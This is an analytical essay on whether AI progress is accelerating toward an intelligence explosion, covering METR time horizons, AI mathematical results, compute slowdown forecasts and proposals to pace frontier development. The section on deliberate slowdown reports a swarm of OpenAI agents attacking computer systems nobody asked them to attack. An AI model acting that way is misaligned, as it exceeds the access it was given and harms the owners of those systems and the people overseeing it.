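Reports that credit AI make up most of the increase in reported flaws for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft reports credit AI, although Microsoft has said that AI is helping defenders find more flaws. The number of flaws may also overstate progress, because severe flaws have generally increased less and the number that attackers are known to have exploited has grown slowly. Some of the rise may reflect more money and effort. In April, for example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of its model Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.

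Progress in mathematics is harder to measure. The number of monthly papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that scientific papers did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. METR therefore also checked well-known lists of open problems. It found that AI had helped solve three problems or parts of problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

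METR examined seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the NanoGPT contest, the speed of commercial optimization software and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not increased recently. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, AI cut the record time by about 23%, but people had made gains of similar size before. NanoGPT progress became more regular after September 2025, and METR could not tell whether unreported use of AI was the reason.

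METR was surprised not to see more progress in algorithms, because AI systems had recently improved on the best results for several optimization problems at very low cost. AI may be worse at this kind of work, or people may have spent less on it than on finding security flaws. Some of the records are also sparse because the optimization software has only one release a year.

Secrecy is another likely reason, and the most important one for judging whether an intelligence explosion is imminent. An AI company may never publish a better training method, because the method gives it an advantage over competitors. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps build frontier models, which could prevent outsiders from matching what Anthropic's own researchers can do. Slow progress in public algorithms is therefore only weak evidence of slow progress inside the companies.

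### What AI has solved in mathematics

The three results that METR counted concern problems from lists by leading mathematicians. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In 1998, Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his list of 18 problems for the next century. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the 100 problems on a list kept by Ben Green, and Astra, also an OpenAI model, answered half of another.

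These lists are too short to establish that the pace of solutions has increased. People had already solved four of Smale's problems without AI. On Green's list, mathematicians solved just under two problems a year from 2019 to 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, three more solutions appeared, one of them partial, and AI contributed to two. The much longer list of Paul Erdős's problems shows a clearer rise in 2026, with many solutions credited to AI. But METR had to infer the dates from the papers cited, and the pace had also risen in 2024 for reasons it could not explain. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry has no solutions credited to AI.

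In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made any new discovery. By November 2026, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he was citing a model that had solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI can now settle questions that specialists had left open, which is a large part of what people mean by research ability. Some of this work needs little expert guidance. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in which an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR notes that human expertise can also enter through training, the choice of problems and the checking of answers.

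Success in mathematics may still carry over poorly to AI research. Failed proofs matter little when a computer can check them cheaply, but failed ideas would be expensive in AI research that needs large experiments. If each test took a $1 million training run and one idea in ten worked, each success would cost about $10 million.

Even a major theoretical discovery about algorithms may save little computing. AI training relies heavily on multiplying matrices, and one of METR's seven measures is the exponent that describes how fast the number of steps this takes grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010, all proved by people, lowered the exponent from 2.3737 to 2.3713. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would save only about 2% of the steps, even if the new methods added no overhead. Theoretical computer science could therefore advance much faster without noticeably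 reducing the computing needed to train AI.

Public records can also mislead because companies decide when to publish. If a company saved up hundreds of its model's mathematical results and released them on a single day, the record would show a sudden jump, even though the model had not gained all that ability overnight. Someone who checked the record a day earlier would have seriously underestimated what AI could do. AI companies have less reason to publish better training methods than mathematical results, so a similar advance in AI research could stay out of the public record for much longer.

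## Capability trends and earlier predictions of a plateau

Tests of AI models track progress more consistently than discoveries do, because researchers can give each new model the same tasks. By late 2026, the tests showed no plateau (a marked slowing of capability growth) in work that a computer can check. AI was weaker at work that needs judgment, and there is less evidence on how fast it is improving at such work.

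### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known test measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

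*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Todd writes for 80,000 Hours that it doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since, an increase in yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to eightfold. The table gives METR's estimates for four leading models.

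| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 14 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview then passed 16 hours. The horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. Todd gives about one hour for Opus 4.6, and the best models reached about three hours by September.

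The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that unreliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. He is right that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. But the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon has also grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, and reached three hours about a year after the 50% horizon did.

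If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month, or about 170 hours, in the summer of 2028. If it returned to the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2030, about a year and a half later. That delay matters if growth in chips and people slows between 2028 and 2032.

### Why the test ran out of long tasks

METR can find the point at which an agent fails half the time only if it has enough tasks that the agent fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The longest took 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are slow to produce because someone has to design days of self-contained work that a computer can score,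 then find professionals to do it.

The estimates were rough even before that. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) in January that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In a METR (2026) note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry estimated that one possible correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though he could not rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%. A 30% cut is only about half a doubling, or two months of progress. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR changed its task collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

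A test that has become too easy can also give a false impression of a plateau. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. Its successors were better models, but their scores rose only a little, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% a year later for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

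METR published a harder version of its test on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

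Even a perfect exponential trend can't rule out a later plateau, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling to its data because tiny differences in the early points would imply very different ceilings. Predicting whether the trend will last requires looking at what is driving it.

### The plateau that many people saw in 2024

In 2024 many people thought AI progress was slowing because ever larger pretraining runs no longer seemed to bring much improvement. OpenAI later published data that partly support this view. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the pretraining loss of the company's models, which reflects how well they predict text, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

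Larger runs still worked, however. GPT-4.5, a bigger model from the same period, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Pretraining has also improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits testing the models on only a small amount of text. The data are still good enough to show that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from sources other than pretraining.

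It came from using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and the model writes out its reasoning step by step. If the answer is right, the developer adjusts the model to make it more likely to reason that way again. The developer then repeats this with many other problems.

Training models by reinforcing reasoning that reached correct answers didn't seem to work before 2023, because models made too many mistakes along the way. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it is right 82% of the time. A model that almost never reaches the correct answer gives the developer little to reinforce, while a slightly more reliable one can improve quickly.

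AI models made large gains on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing. In autumn 2024, OpenAI's o1, built from GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, scored 70%, about as well as PhD holders in each field. Its successor, o3, scored higher than the experts three months later. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon reproduced many of o1's results after spending only about $1 million on compute for reinforcement learning, according to 80,000 Hours.

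The method also eased the shortage of training data, since new models could learn from checked solutions produced by earlier models. These developments happened outside pretraining, so someone who followed only pretraining in 2024 would have missed them.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time shift

Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because they had hardly used it before. It took up a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes up most of it. Like the rise in AI's share of advanced chip production, this increase can't be repeated.

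Suppose reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years, while total training compute grows fourfold a year. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over the two years, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall to the fourfold rate of total training compute. If a chip shortage slows growth in the total, growth in reinforcement learning compute slows too.

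*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, used this reasoning to predict that the horizon would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. One commenter thought the 80% horizon already showed such a slowdown, with rapid gains up to o3 and slower ones afterwards. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November counts against the prediction so far, although 2027 is still to come. Other sources of progress may have made up for slower growth in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining has improved again, and METR thinks AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

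Bouchard (2025) is much more pessimistic in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, citing Ord's calculation that expanding reinforcement learning by the same factor again as companies already have would take a million new data centres and five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. This is a strong argument against relying on more compute alone, but a weaker one against progress in general, because better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, as Anthropic's recent models show.

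### High scores and ordinary work

AI has improved at mathematics faster than even optimists expected. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the model could solve almost none of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems from Epoch AI. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4, an even harder set that Epoch AI had released just over a year earlier. Epoch AI has since moved on to 50 unsolved research problems whose answers a computer can check, and it listed six of them as solved by AI in September 2026.

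Some other abilities are well behind. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. If the same ratio held for a model with a 16-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual tasks would be 10 to 24 minutes. That is a serious weakness today, but with a doubling time of four months, AI would close a gap of that size in about two years. There are signs of such progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was terrible at Pokémon in early 2025, while Claude Fable 5 has finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only what it saw on the screen, about as fast as a person.

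Results from real research are more mixed. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, at least for success rates in this range. But success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

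High reliability is much further off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous allowance for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

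Part of that gap comes from how METR times people. The professionals it times start with no knowledge of the project, and an expert who knows the work well may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as taking 160 minutes might take an OpenAI researcher only 16. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, real time horizons at 80% success are three to four times shorter than the estimates from tests.

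More important for the question of a plateau, Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend. Four months is a short period, but if this continues, AI will need human checking for much longer than the test scores suggest.

### Work without checkable answers

Todd thinks the strongest argument for a plateau is that reinforcement learning suits only some kinds of work. It needs quick, clear feedback, which is rare in work such as choosing a research direction. AI could then become superhuman at well-defined problems but remain poor at deciding which problems to work on.

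METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

METR's earlier results provide little evidence about such work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways the original tasks differ from real jobs, most of which METR had acknowledged. A computer could score every task, no task involved dealing with other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also argues that METR based its human completion times on a small and biased sample of people.

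Some evidence suggests that progress spreads beyond checkable work. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, although the company does not seem to have trained it specifically for that. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in its earlier collection but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. If the same is true of work that requires judgment, AI will master it later but will not stall. The November results can't settle this because they measure how good models are now, not how quickly they improved.

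Developers can also use AI to grade answers that conventional software can't check. Judging a business strategy is usually easier than devising one, so a model might learn from another model's grades. The philosophy result is a problem for this approach, because a model that judges arguments worse than people do would pass some of its mistakes on to its successor. Developers would still need human experts to catch them.

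### Learning on the job

Another reason to expect a plateau is that models don't learn from experience as employees do. Dwarkesh Patel expects this limitation to hold AI back for years.

Bouchard makes a stronger version of the argument, using AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first studied a large set of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. By a generous estimate, a professional needs 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Some leading players thought AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because opponents who met it repeatedly worked out how to beat it, while it could not adapt to them. Bouchard thinks AI that learns this slowly can't do research, because research changes constantly, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

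The comparison shows that AI learns inefficiently, but inefficient learners can still become very good when practice is easy to get, as AlphaStar did when it reached the top league. Bouchard also argued in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and took this as evidence that language models can't go beyond their training data. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have refuted that claim, which makes such extreme confidence hard to defend.

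They haven't refuted the rest of the argument. A model can solve an open problem without remembering anything from the last one it attempted, but that lack of memory would be a severe handicap in a job that depends on months of accumulated knowledge about colleagues, code and failed attempts. 80,000 Hours suggests that more pretraining and longer context windows, which let a model take in more information at once, might make up for much of this handicap. Greenblatt's reply to Patel, that companies could automate AI research before models learn as efficiently as people, also remains plausible.

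### Long projects with much context

Some researchers expect the time horizon to grow faster and faster, because they think an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks already has the skills for tasks that take several months. A commenter on Todd's spring article disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically able to guide a million-line project over several years. Senior staff have to know what to build and how its parts will fit together long before anyone can test the result.

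AI can keep working on one problem for a long time. OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in solving a Millennium Prize problem. But a large volume of reasoning may consist mostly of parallel attempts, while a long project requires each decision to take account of earlier ones. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

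Existing measurements don't settle the dispute, because they don't show how AI would perform on a project that lasts months and depends on knowing its history. METR's tasks are long but need little background knowledge. OpenAI's research tasks involve real projects, but the published success rates cover only a day's work or less.

If AI stays poor at such projects, its progress could slow for economic reasons too. Todd describes how companies would first automate the well-defined work that AI does best, and then revenue would stop growing. Cheaper open models would catch up and reduce the leading companies' profits, leaving them with less money for chips and research. A weakness in judgment or memory could therefore end the scale-up even if factories could supply more chips.

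## What follows if growth slows before AI can do AI research

If growth in compute and the research workforce slows before AI can take over AI research, progress will probably continue at a lower rate. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Todd roughly estimates that if compute grows by only about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically, he estimates it would take five to seven.

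A simple calculation gives similar results. Suppose growth in training compute falls from fourfold to 1.56-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency still triples each year. Effective compute would then take 3.2 years to grow as much as it previously did in two. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the same increase would take 6.2 years. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how much algorithmic progress relies on growth in compute.

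### How slower compute growth would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. In their model, the time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) rises with effective training compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, but the only input to research is compute for experiments, with no term for human or AI researchers. Algorithmic efficiency ends up growing in proportion to compute, and so does the horizon. If compute takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

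According to Whitfill and colleagues' theory, a tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the horizon by the same factor at every scale. They tested this on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of compute. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The largest models gained somewhat less, and two families are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

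One forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that its compute will grow at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At an 80% success rate, AI reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than it would have on the old trend, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. The delays are longer if larger training runs bring shrinking gains, and there are hints of this in the biggest Llama and Qwen models. In that case, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

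Those dates are already too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can finish doubled every seven months, but by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The faster pace is also hard to explain with the model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The model can still account for the acceleration if compute for experiments grew unusually fast, which is possible. But METR attributes the acceleration mostly to AI labour, which the model leaves out.

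Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI-run research out of their forecast rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. The forecast describes what happens if AI does not take over research, so it can't be used as evidence that this takeover won't happen. They also test the effect of adding human researchers, using OpenAI's recent staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. With that growth included, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

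The proportional rule is still useful with newer figures. The table starts with an 80% horizon of three hours in September 2026 and doubles it every four months. In the last column, compute growth drops in January 2028 from threefold a year to 1.56-fold a year, and the horizon's growth slows in proportion.

| Task length at 80% success | Present pace continues | Compute slows in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
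| One working month | August 2028 | July 2029 |
| One working year | October 2029 | June 2032 |

A slowdown in 2028 would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by about 11 months, and AI that can do year-long tasks by more than two and a half years. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks on METR's test may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. If he is right, the slowdown would delay automated AI research by about a year, but the delay would be much longer if automating research requires AI that can manage year-long projects.

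### Physical limits and lost funding

The effect on the annual chance of an explosion also depends on why growth slows. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects compute, investment and energy use to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood and tight regulation among the most credible reasons this growth might not continue.

If a physical limit causes the slowdown, such as the supply of lithography machines, compute keeps growing at perhaps 1.5-fold a year. If investors lose confidence, companies may stop adding chips for a few years and then resume. The table compares these cases after four years of 12-fold growth, using the worked example in which the threshold lies somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. It applies the research equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2. In the funding case, compute stays fixed for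 three years and then grows threefold a year.

| Cause of the slowdown | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 19% | 23% | 31% | 44% |
| Physical limits | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Funding collapse, then recovery | 6% | 5% | 4% | 14% |

A funding collapse lowers the annual chance further than physical limits do, but the chance rebounds when funding recovers. The total chance over the four years is about 34% with physical limits and 26% with a collapse and recovery. A collapse would also return advanced chip production to phones and PCs. AI companies could later win that production back and repeat part of the scale-up, which would be impossible if AI already used nearly all of it.

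A recovery in growth after a collapse is doubtful. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) points to the dot-com boom, when the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. The industry survived the crash and became far larger, but in the quarter-century since 2000 its revenue has doubled at most twice after inflation. If AI followed that pattern, the 14% in the table would be too high, and the years after a collapse would look more like the row for physical limits.

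A war over Taiwan would impose a physical limit much more abruptly. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. Todd expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of leading AI chips. He thinks progress could continue for a while on chips already installed, and that new American factories might restore supply within a couple of years. War might also bring enormous government investment in AI.

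### A deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also slow AI on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

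Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and have outside evaluators confirm it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

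Anthropic's main rivals agreed, at least in public. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI had already paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold until new safeguards were ready.

These leaders did not all have the same thing in mind. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do almost nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

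In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model internally to develop its successors, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and that Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial".

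A six-week halt would offset only a small part of the recent acceleration. If Anthropic worked at twice its earlier pace but made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

A compulsory wait could matter much more once AI does most of the research, because it would set a minimum length for each round of improvement. If each round took one month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 300-fold, and a 60-day wait to about 16-fold. The real effect would be smaller, since the previous model could keep working during the wait. At present, a new generation of models takes many months, so a 14-day wait changes little.

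Pausing also postpones more of the chance of an explosion than it removes. In the worked example, suppose companies keep buying chips throughout year three but stop training better models and looking for better algorithms. The chance of an explosion that year falls from 14% to zero. In year four they can use two years' growth in compute at once, and the chance rises to 21%, compared with 16% without the pause. The pause therefore reduces the two-year total from about 28% to 21%. If the companies had kept improving their algorithms in private, the total would have stayed at about 28%, all of it in year four.

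A slowdown that also limited chip production would have a more lasting effect, but it would need government support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto says that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since moved somewhat closer to Amodei, who says that its accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their bill would remove the chance of an explosion instead of postponing it, but only for as long as every country able to build such AI enforced a similar law.

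Outsiders would also need to know whether companies were holding back. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators might not be able to tell a company that had stopped improving its models from one that was keeping its improvements secret.

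### What remains when the scale-up ends

Anyone who claims that an explosion recedes after the scale-up has to account for what the scale-up leaves behind. Chips already in data centres keep running, researchers who moved into AI keep their skills, and developers keep every useful method they have found.

Even if compute grows more slowly, at 1.56-fold a year, the world will have about 85 times as much after a decade. If AI became able to do all AI research in 2040 instead of 2030, it would have 85 times as much compute to run on. With λ at 0.6, its research would start about 14 times as fast, before counting better algorithms. An explosion that began late could therefore be much more sudden than one that began during the scale-up.

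A larger stock of chips also affects whether an explosion happens. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how capable AI is and how much of the research it can do, but not directly on how fast the number of chips is growing. If progress slows to 40% of its former rate, AI takes two and a half times as long to reach a given level of ability, but still reaches it unless progress stops first. On this view, slower growth lowers the chance of an explosion in any given year, as the argument says, but the total chance could stay the same, spread over more years.

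Diminishing returns are the strongest reason to doubt that waiting will be enough to reach AI that can do AI research. Suppose the research workforce and the stock of chips level off while efficiency is tripling each year. In Jones's equation with β at 1.2, efficiency then doubles in the first year, rises by about 45% in the second and by about 30% in the third. The real slowdown might be worse, because some of the best methods pay off only in much larger training runs.

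Companies also have to pay for electricity, repairs and eventually replacement chips to maintain the computing capacity they already have. If AI revenue disappoints, they may lay off researchers or move them to products that earn money sooner. Suppliers may cancel expansions that take years to restart. Todd's most pessimistic scenario combines these problems with AI that remains poor at long, ill-defined work. If the present economy can't produce enough compute to overcome that weakness, he thinks the world could look fairly normal for decades, apart from a good deal of automation.

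Physical limits alone probably wouldn't have such a lasting effect, since compute would still grow by half each year. At an annual chance of about 10%, as in the worked example, an explosion in the 2030s is still quite possible. The chance becomes very small only if the threshold is far away or progress nearly stops.

### Erdil's case for a slower route

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks an explosion is more likely to begin in the wider economy than in AI research. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He put the chance of a software-driven surge within a decade at only about 10%. He defined such a surge as algorithmic progress becoming ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

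Erdil's estimate for remote work begins with revenue. He calculated that people earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely, so AI that could do all of it might earn about that much. If revenue at the chip company Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had risen by roughly the same amount each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. Erdil assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

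AI developers' revenue has since grown much faster than Erdil expected of the industry. If it keeps growing 5.5-fold a year, as it was in September 2026, it will pass $20 trillion in just over three years. If his 30% slowdown applies from now on, it will take about 14 years, until around 2040. So if growth slows as he assumed, the rapid growth of 2026 brings his date forward by only about five years.

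Erdil also expects AI workers to need a lot of compute. Computers are billions of times as fast as people at arithmetic, but he estimates that they are only about 1,000 times as fast at translation and less than ten times as fast at tasks such as online research. People evolved to be good at physical and practical work, so he expects AI's advantage to be smallest there. He thinks a reasonable date for automating remote work is when all AI systems together can perform 10^26 operations a second, about ten times as many as all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second.

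Compute can reach that level even if it stops tripling every year. If it triples each year until the end of 2028 and then grows 1.56-fold a year, it equals Erdil's estimate for all human brains in about 2036 and passes ten times that estimate in about 2041. His forecast is therefore consistent with the scale-up ending on schedule.

He also gives a reason to expect ordinary work to matter more than research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett note that American labour productivity has grown by an average of about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute about half of that growth to giving workers more equipment and other capital, and only a fifth to research and development. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its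 value outside research, and its owners could reinvest the proceeds in chips, factories and further automation.

According to Erdil and Barnett, this reinvestment eventually makes the whole economy grow much faster, perhaps ten times as fast as today, which they call a "general automation explosion". Besides software, it would require companies to build chip factories and power plants, and robots to do much of the physical work. Robotics still lags behind other uses of AI, so this loop would probably start slowly.

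They doubt that AI will automate research first, because a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that AI could do only six through abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do the entire job, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

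This argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and AI is far better at software than at ordinary on-screen office tasks. AI companies also have strong reasons to use AI for their own research, even if other uses are worth more to the economy. Research is a small part of the economy, but it could still be the first part in which feedback becomes strong.

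Erdil and Barnett make a better argument when they point out that AI research needs experiments, which require compute. One study estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the same were true of AI researchers and compute, with equal weight on each, an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort only about fivefold without more compute. Epoch AI concludes that a software-only explosion would then end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity for AI research, and Erdil accepts that his objections to a software-only explosion are not very strong.

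Evidence since 2025 counts somewhat against his view. He and Barnett argued that decades of better programming tools had sped up research only marginally, but METR now attributes to AI most of a doubling in the pace of research at Anthropic. A doubling is still well short of the tenfold acceleration he gave a 10% chance. He has also changed his forecasts before. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away. He also has a commercial interest in broad automation. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu, another former Epoch AI researcher, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

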